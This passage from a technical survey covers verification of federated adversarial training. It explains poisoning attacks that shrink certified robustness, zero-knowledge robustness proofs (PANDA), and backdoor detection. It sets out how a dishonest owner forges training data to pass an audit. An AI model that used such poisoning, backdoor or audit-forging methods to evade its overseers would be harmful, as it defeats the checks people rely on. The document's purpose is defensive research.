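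*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) shows how a system could enforce training instructions. The system records the training settings and permitted data in a file called a manifest, and the proof contains the manifest's hash. A trainer that changes a setting or skips a step can't produce a valid proof. The manifest could also include the PGD settings. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training make the training procedure public. This may matter to a company with trade secrets, but in a federation the clients already know the procedure.

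Adversarial training could cause a problem for systems that repeat the calculation, such as OPFL. Because PGD follows only the sign of each pixel's gradient, a tiny rounding difference in a gradient close to zero can move the pixel in the opposite direction. Over ten steps, the client and the committee could end up with noticeably different adversarial examples and weight updates, even though both were honest. The limits would have to be wider, though nobody seems to have measured by how much, and wider limits would leave more room for forgeries.

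Verification would at least show whether a client had done adversarial training or only claimed to. Proofs would not help clients that lack the computing power for adversarial training, because producing one takes far more computation than the training itself. Hardware attestation is more realistic for these clients because its overhead is a fraction of the training time.

### Correct training on bad data

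A client can alter its data before committing to them, train exactly as instructed, and still produce a valid proof. Su and colleagues say that their system does not prevent this. Sentinel keeps the dataset unchanged during training but doesn't check what was in it at the start. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), describes the same limit for data fetched from the internet, where trusted computing can guarantee the source of the data but not that they are correct.

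Bad data can specifically damage robustness, as Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) demonstrated in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*. They attacked models certified by a form of randomised smoothing that takes the most common answer over the noisy copies of an image. If the most common class appears with probability $p_A$ and the next with probability $p_B$, no change shorter than

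$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.25$, a split of 90% to 10% gives a certified radius of 0.32, and a split of 60% to 40% gives only 0.06. The average certified radius is the mean over the test images, counting misclassified ones as zero.

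The attacker wants to lower this average for one class, such as ships, by slightly changing training images of that class. It looks for altered images $u$ that solve

$$\min_u\; R\big(\theta^*(u)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(u)=\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{robust}}(D_{\text{clean}}\cup D_u;\theta),\qquad \|u_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon,$$

where $R$ is the average certified radius of the target class and $x_i$ is the original of image $u_i$. In words, the attacker predicts which model robust training will produce from the altered data, and adjusts the images until that model is as weak as possible. The images keep their correct labels, and no pixel changes by more than 0.1 on MNIST or 0.03 on CIFAR-10 (about 8/255), so a person checking the data would see nothing wrong.

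Mehra and colleagues tested three training methods. Gaussian augmentation trains on noisy images, MACER directly maximises the certified radius, and SmoothAdv does adversarial training with PGD. The table gives results for the target class at $\sigma=0.25$, averaged over five training runs.

| Training method | Dataset | Average certified radius, clean → poisoned | Reduction | Certified accuracy, clean → poisoned |
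|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | MNIST | 0.896 → 0.325 | 64% | 98.92% → 71.96% |
| Gaussian augmentation | CIFAR-10 | 0.521 → 0.059 | 89% | 85.76% → 26.84% |
| MACER | MNIST | 0.915 → 0.431 | 53% | 99.64% → 79.81% |
| MACER | CIFAR-10 | 0.593 → 0.379 | 36% | 83.84% → 72.41% |
| SmoothAdv | MNIST | 0.896 → 0.672 | 25% | 99.16% → 93.21% |
| SmoothAdv | CIFAR-10 | 0.504 → 0.271 | 46% | 78.76% → 55.78% |

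The paper's headline result is a reduction of more than 30% in the radius. With adversarial training, the radius fell by less than that on MNIST (25% to 27%, depending on the noise level), but not on CIFAR-10.

The models themselves became weaker, so the fall in certified radius was not just an artefact of certification. With Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10, the average change that PGD needed to fool the smoothed model fell from 1.75 to 0.13. The altered images also worked against training methods and network designs other than those the attacker had prepared them for. But an attacker must plan for robust training. Images designed to ruin ordinary training cut accuracy on the target class from 92.71% to 0.36% when the model was trained that way, but only from 79.48% to 74.95% under SmoothAdv.

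The certificates remain valid after the attack, so an owner who certifies each class separately would see the damage, but an overall average could hide it. If all ten classes had a radius of 0.504 and one fell to 0.271, the average would drop by less than 5%.

These experiments were not federated. A malicious client would have a harder task because it can't see the other clients' data, which it would need to predict the final model accurately, and it holds only some of the images in the target class. For a simple linear classifier with one input, Mehra and colleagues prove that altering a fraction $\alpha$ of the class by up to $\epsilon$ has the same effect as altering the whole class by up to $\alpha\epsilon$. A client with a tenth of the ship images would then have a tenth of the influence. Whether neural networks trained in a federation behave similarly is an open question.

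If scanners signed their images and the proof of training checked every signature, this attack would fail and clients could not use invented test images. A client could still mislabel the images unless someone else had signed the labels.

### Which attacks verification would stop

The next table assumes that the server checks every update and that attackers can't break the cryptography or the hardware. The middle column applies to a full proof of training, such as Kaizen's, or to attested training on the client's device. The last column applies to a proof like the one by Lesaignoux and colleagues.

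| Attack | Verified client training | Verified aggregation by the server |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading a distilled model | Stopped if the loss and temperature are fixed | Stopped only if the filter rejects the upload |
| Removing robustness with boosted uploads | Stopped | Stopped only if the filter rejects the uploads |
| Shifting each parameter slightly to prevent convergence | Stopped | Stopped only if the filter rejects the uploads |
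| Doing ordinary training instead of adversarial training | Stopped if the PGD settings are fixed | Not stopped |
| Training a chat model on harmful answers | Not stopped | Stopped only if the filter rejects the uploads |
| Slightly altering correctly labelled images | Not stopped | Stopped only if the filter rejects the uploads |
| Reporting a false robustness score | Not stopped | Not stopped |
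| Replacing the combined model on the server | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Planting a backdoor in the initial weights | Not stopped without verified randomness | Not stopped |

Verified training also limits the influence of a client that poisons its data, although it doesn't prevent the poisoning. The client can no longer multiply its update by 40, so under plain averaging its influence stays proportional to the amount of data it claims to have. The server would have to cap that amount or weight all clients equally, because a client could otherwise commit to thousands of copies of the same poisoned images. Under Krum, the limit disappears whenever the server selects the poisoned update.

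## Auditing the finished model with private proofs and fresh test data

An auditor can also test only the finished model, without checking how the clients trained. This could reveal the effects of poisoned data, which proofs of training do not detect. But the owner may want to keep the weights secret, and anyone who knows the test inputs in advance can prepare a model that does well on them and badly on everything else. In the summer of 2026, one group of researchers published a way to prove robustness without revealing the weights, and another showed how a dishonest owner can exploit known test data.

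### How CROWN bounds a network

Many of today's leading tools build on the certifier CROWN. It works backwards from the output until it has a bound that is a linear function of the inputs, whereas DeepZ works forward from the inputs.

Take the small network from the DeepZ example again, where the logit of the right class is $2x_1+x_2$ and that of the wrong class is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. The original inputs are still both 0.25, but the budget is now 0.15, so each input can lie between 0.1 and 0.4, and $z=x_1-x_2$ between −0.3 and 0.3. On that range the ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its two end points, which is $0.5z+0.15$. CROWN puts this line in place of the ReLU:

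$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-(2x_1+x_2)\;\le\;0.5(x_1-x_2)+0.15-2x_1-x_2\;=\;0.15-1.5x_1-1.5x_2 .$$

The largest value of a linear function $a\cdot x+d$ within a budget $\epsilon$ of $x_0$ is

$$a\cdot x_0+d+\epsilon\sum_i|a_i| ,$$

which here is $-0.75+0.15+0.45=-0.15$. The wrong class therefore always has the lower logit, and the answer is certified. At the earlier budget of 0.25 the same calculation gives +0.25 and certification fails, as it did with DeepZ.

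If a ReLU enters the sum with a negative weight, CROWN bounds it from below with either the line 0 or the line $z$. In a deeper network, CROWN needs the range of every hidden unit before it can choose the lines, so it repeats the backward calculation for each layer in turn. With $m$ layers of $n$ units, the computation grows as $m^2n^3$.

### Proving the bounds without revealing the weights

Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, presented PANDA, which wraps CROWN in a zero-knowledge proof:

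1. The owner and the auditor agree on an input, a budget and the claim to be proved. The network's architecture is public.
2. The owner runs CROWN in private, with whole numbers in place of decimals, because the proof system cannot handle ordinary decimal arithmetic.
3. The owner commits to the weights and to every intermediate result.
4. The owner proves that each result follows from the earlier ones, that every line really bounds its activation function, and that the final bound supports the claim.

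The owner doesn't have to prove how it chose the lines, which saves a lot of work for S-shaped activation functions such as tanh, where CROWN finds a good line by a slow search. Checking a line requires comparing it with the curve at only four points. The gap between a line and a smooth curve is smallest either at an end of the range or where the two have the same slope, and an S-shaped curve has any given slope at no more than two points. If the line is on the correct side of the curve at both ends and at those two points, it is valid across the range. Zhong and colleagues designed the check so that the auditor doesn't learn which points fall inside the range, since that would leak information about the weights.

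A ReLU requires little searching. The owner shows that the upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the range and that the lower line has a slope of 0 or 1.

### Time per input and size of network

Zhong and colleagues report that PANDA can produce a proof for a network of 2.9 million parameters in five minutes, and that an auditor can verify it in ten seconds. These are average times for a single input on one processor core, from tests on networks that classify MNIST digits.

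| Network | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size | CROWN without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 20 hidden units, ReLU | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB | 0.0001 s |
| 4 layers, 1,024 units per hidden layer, ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | 0.44 s |
| The same, adversarially trained | 172 s | 9.0 s | 16 MB | 0.45 s |
| 4 layers, 1,024 units per hidden layer, tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 0.46 s |

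For the large ReLU network, the proof takes about 500 times as long to produce as the certificate. A complete proof would take somewhat longer, because the timed prototype leaves out the part of the cryptography that hides the weights. Zhong and colleagues expect that part to add only a small constant factor.

This is still a big advance on FairProof, the earlier system in the comparison, which handled networks of about 100 parameters. FairProof enumerates every combination of active and inactive ReLUs, so its running time grows exponentially. On the smallest MNIST network in the table, it ran for more than an hour without finishing on four of five inputs and ran out of memory on the fifth.

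The largest network in the tests has 2.9 million parameters but only 3,072 hidden units, because all the networks are fully connected and so have many weights per unit. The small MNIST network that Zizzo and colleagues certified had more hidden units than that, and the largest network that Singh and colleagues certified with DeepZ had nearly 29 times as many. Ordinary certifiers have improved since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round of a yearly contest that compares their speed and scalability on the same hardware. Zhong and colleagues took two of their test problems from earlier rounds, but those networks have hidden layers of only 64 and 128 units. PANDA has not yet been shown to work on the kind of CIFAR-10 model that most research on federated adversarial training uses.

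Rounding is another weakness, because PANDA proves statements about the rounded calculation, and Zhong and colleagues have not proved that these imply robustness, even for a rounded version of the network. In their tests, the rounded bounds differed from the ordinary ones by 0.01% on the large ReLU network and by 6.3% on the tanh network, and PANDA certified every input that CROWN did. These results are reassuring for models built honestly, but less so for networks designed to exploit the rounding, as Szász and colleagues did with ordinary certifiers. Azkaban, a similar system based on DeepZ, controls the rounding error rigorously, but its proofs are larger and take longer to produce.

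### Passing an audit with forged training data

A valid proof about the test inputs may not establish anything about other inputs. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an insurer that saves money by denying claims. To find out whether the insurer's model is accurate, an auditor sends the insurer a set of test cases. The insurer then commits to a model and proves its accuracy on those cases.

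The insurer cheats by forging its training data to include every test case with the right label. Around each one, it adds near-copies with one feature moved slightly up or down, and labels them all "deny". For $d$ features, that makes $2d$ copies per test case. It then trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, until each final group contains only one label. Luck and colleagues prove that such a tree approves only claims that are almost identical to one of the test cases. The tree therefore denies nearly everyone else, even though it has perfect accuracy in the audit.

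In the experiments, the audit set usually contained 1,000 cases. One attack produced a model with over 99% accuracy on the audit data and less than 30% on fresh cases from the same population. A similar attack on fairness audits produced models that treated men and women alike in the audit and almost as differently as possible in use. The attacks also worked when the owner knew only part of the audit data.

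Every proof in such an audit is valid, because the owner did commit to the model and the model does have the stated accuracy on the test cases. Adding a proof of training doesn't expose the forgery, since the owner trained correctly on the forged data. Comparing the training data with the test data doesn't expose it either, because the forger can add extra copies of the test cases until the averages match. In the experiments, the forged data resembled the audit data more closely than honest data did.

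The evidence is strongest for decision trees, which can memorise individual cases exactly. On employment records, neural networks scored 88.82% on the audit data and 69.83% on other data, averaged over ten runs. This 19-point gap is enough to make an audit misleading, but Luck and colleagues describe their work on neural networks as preliminary.

They did not attack robustness audits, and their method would have to change to do so. It puts wrong answers right next to the test inputs, which a robustness certificate rules out. A forger would have to place the wrong answers just outside the perturbation budget. Photographs leave plenty of room for this, because two different pictures nearly always differ by far more than 8/255 in some pixel. The 2021 attacker who knew the server's certification images tried something similar and succeeded only at a small budget, so forging robustness is probably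 harder than forging accuracy. Nobody appears to have tested how much harder it is on a large network.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of them, as designed, were open to forged data. The other three didn't specify when the owner sees the audit data but suggested using public datasets, which would make them vulnerable. The nine were chosen to illustrate the field, so the result doesn't give a general failure rate for such schemes. The cryptography in these schemes was sound, and the problem was what it was used to prove.

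### Committing to the model before drawing the data

The remedy is to use test data that are independent of both the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues achieve this by having the owner commit to the model before the auditor draws the test data at random. The owner then proves the score. Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT follows the same order.

In a federation, the natural prover is the server, because it holds the final model. But the members may not need a private proof. A hospital in a consortium, for example, already has a copy of the model and can run CROWN or AutoAttack on it. Private proofs are useful mainly to outsiders, such as a regulator or a company that wants to buy the model. They are less useful for a keyboard app, because a model is hard to keep secret once it is on a million phones.

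The server can establish which model is being audited by publishing a commitment to the final weights after the last round and opening it privately to the clients. Each client can then check that the commitment matches the model it received. Any later training produces a different model, which needs a new commitment and a new audit. Methods that give each client its own final model likewise need a separate commitment and audit for each one. Customers also need evidence that the answers they receive come from the audited model. Luck and colleagues describe schemes in which the owner proves this for every query, which requires extra computation each time.

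Finding suitable data is harder. Any client in a federation may have influenced the model, so the test data must be new to all of them, not just to a single owner. A consortium of hospitals could use scans from a hospital outside the group, or scans of patients who arrive after the server has published its commitment. The outside hospital's patients or scanners may differ from those the model will be used with. New patients at the member hospitals are more representative, but a dishonest member could pick easy cases. Taking consecutive patients from several members, with dates chosen by a jointly generated random number, would make this harder. An app owner could pay people to type new text.

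PANDA also requires the owner to see the test inputs. For hospitals, this means sending patients' scans to the server, which federated learning is supposed to avoid. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible solution called SecureCROWN, which runs CROWN as a secure two-party computation so that the owners of the model and the data can keep them private from each other. The calculation takes between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the model and the network connection. But the security proof assumes that both sides follow the protocol, and an audit has to allow for the possibility that one of them doesn't.

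A simpler option is to give the model to the outside hospital after the commitment and let it run the tests on its own scans. The auditor then has to trust that hospital's report. This is safer than trusting a client's report, because the hospital had no part in training the model, but it gives up the cryptographic guarantee.

### How many fresh inputs an audit needs

Suppose the auditor draws $n$ inputs independently and measures the share $\hat s$ that the model classifies correctly with a certificate. The true share in the whole population is $s$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

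$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat s-s|\ge\delta\,\big]\le 2e^{-2n\delta^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\delta^2}$$

inputs are enough to keep the error below $\delta$ with confidence $1-\alpha$. For a margin of 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, this gives $\ln(40)/0.0018$, or about 2,050 inputs. The next table applies PANDA's times for the large ReLU network, on one core.

| Margin of error | Fresh inputs | Time to prove | Time to verify | CROWN without a proof |
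|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 738 | 1.9 days | 2 hours | 5 minutes |
| 3 points | 2,050 | 5.4 days | 5.4 hours | 15 minutes |
| 2 points | 4,612 | 12 days | 12 hours | 34 minutes |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 48 days | 49 hours | 2.3 hours |

The adversarially trained version of the network would need 4.1 days instead of 5.4 for the 3-point margin. Each input has its own proof, so 100 cores could finish in just over an hour if they had enough memory. The 2,050 proofs would occupy about 35 gigabytes. These figures are upper limits, because the owner needs no proof for an input that the model gets wrong or that CROWN cannot certify. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, and the usual approximation from opinion polling gives about 1,070 inputs for the same margin.

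The margin matters when the auditor sets a pass mark. Suppose the owner claims a certified accuracy of 60%. To avoid failing an honest owner through bad luck, the auditor accepts any measured score of at least 57%. A model that passes could then have a true score as low as 54%.

The auditor also has to limit repeated attempts. Once the owner has seen the test inputs, it can forge data to fit them, so each audit needs a new set. Even with new inputs, each audit can have up to a 2.5% chance of giving a score at least 3 points too high. An owner who could try 28 slightly different models might have about an even chance of getting one such score. The auditor can allow for this in advance by using more inputs. Keeping all the scores from 20 audits within 3 points, with 95% confidence overall, takes about 3,710 inputs per audit instead of 2,050.

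Unlike a PGD score, a certified score doesn't depend on an attack that a dishonest owner could weaken, and leaving out a proof can only lower it. But the certified score may be too low to be useful. In the 2021 experiments with DeepZ, even the honest models had a certified accuracy of zero at the budget used in training. An audit with CROWN could easily have the same problem, in which case 2,050 fresh inputs would give a precise estimate of a score near zero. An auditor who has the weights can also run AutoAttack on the same inputs to get an upper limit on robust accuracy. The auditor needs about 2,435 inputs to have 95% confidence in both scores together.

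### Perturbations and inputs outside the audit

If the rounding is sound, PANDA's certificates cover changes of up to $\epsilon$ to each input value, including any that would trigger a hidden backdoor. They don't cover a rotated scan, different lighting or a small sticker that changes a few pixels completely. An auditor could test these separately, but a good score on one kind of change doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

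The estimate is also only an average over the population from which the auditor drew the inputs. With ten equally common classes, 2,050 inputs include about 205 from each, so the margin for a single class is 9.5 points. The poisoning attack by Mehra and colleagues weakened just one class, and measuring every class to within 3 points would take about 20,500 inputs and 54 days of proving on one core. Rarer weaknesses are even harder to find. If a model fails on one input in 1,000, a sample of 2,050 has a 13% chance of containing no such input, and any it did contain would hardly affect the score.

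In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) point out that a backdoored model may misbehave only on inputs that never occur naturally, which random sampling won't find. They propose a measure that needs no test data. They make a series of small harmful changes to the weights and record how steadily the training loss responds. An unsteady response can be a sign of overfitting or a backdoor. In their tests, the measure flagged such models even when test accuracy looked normal. For VGG-11, a zero-knowledge proof of the measure took 89 minutes, compared with an estimated 118,671 hours to prove every step of training.

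This measure would be difficult to use in a federation because the prover needs the training data, which are spread across the clients. Tan and colleagues also explicitly assume that the training data are authentic, but a malicious client could supply forged data.
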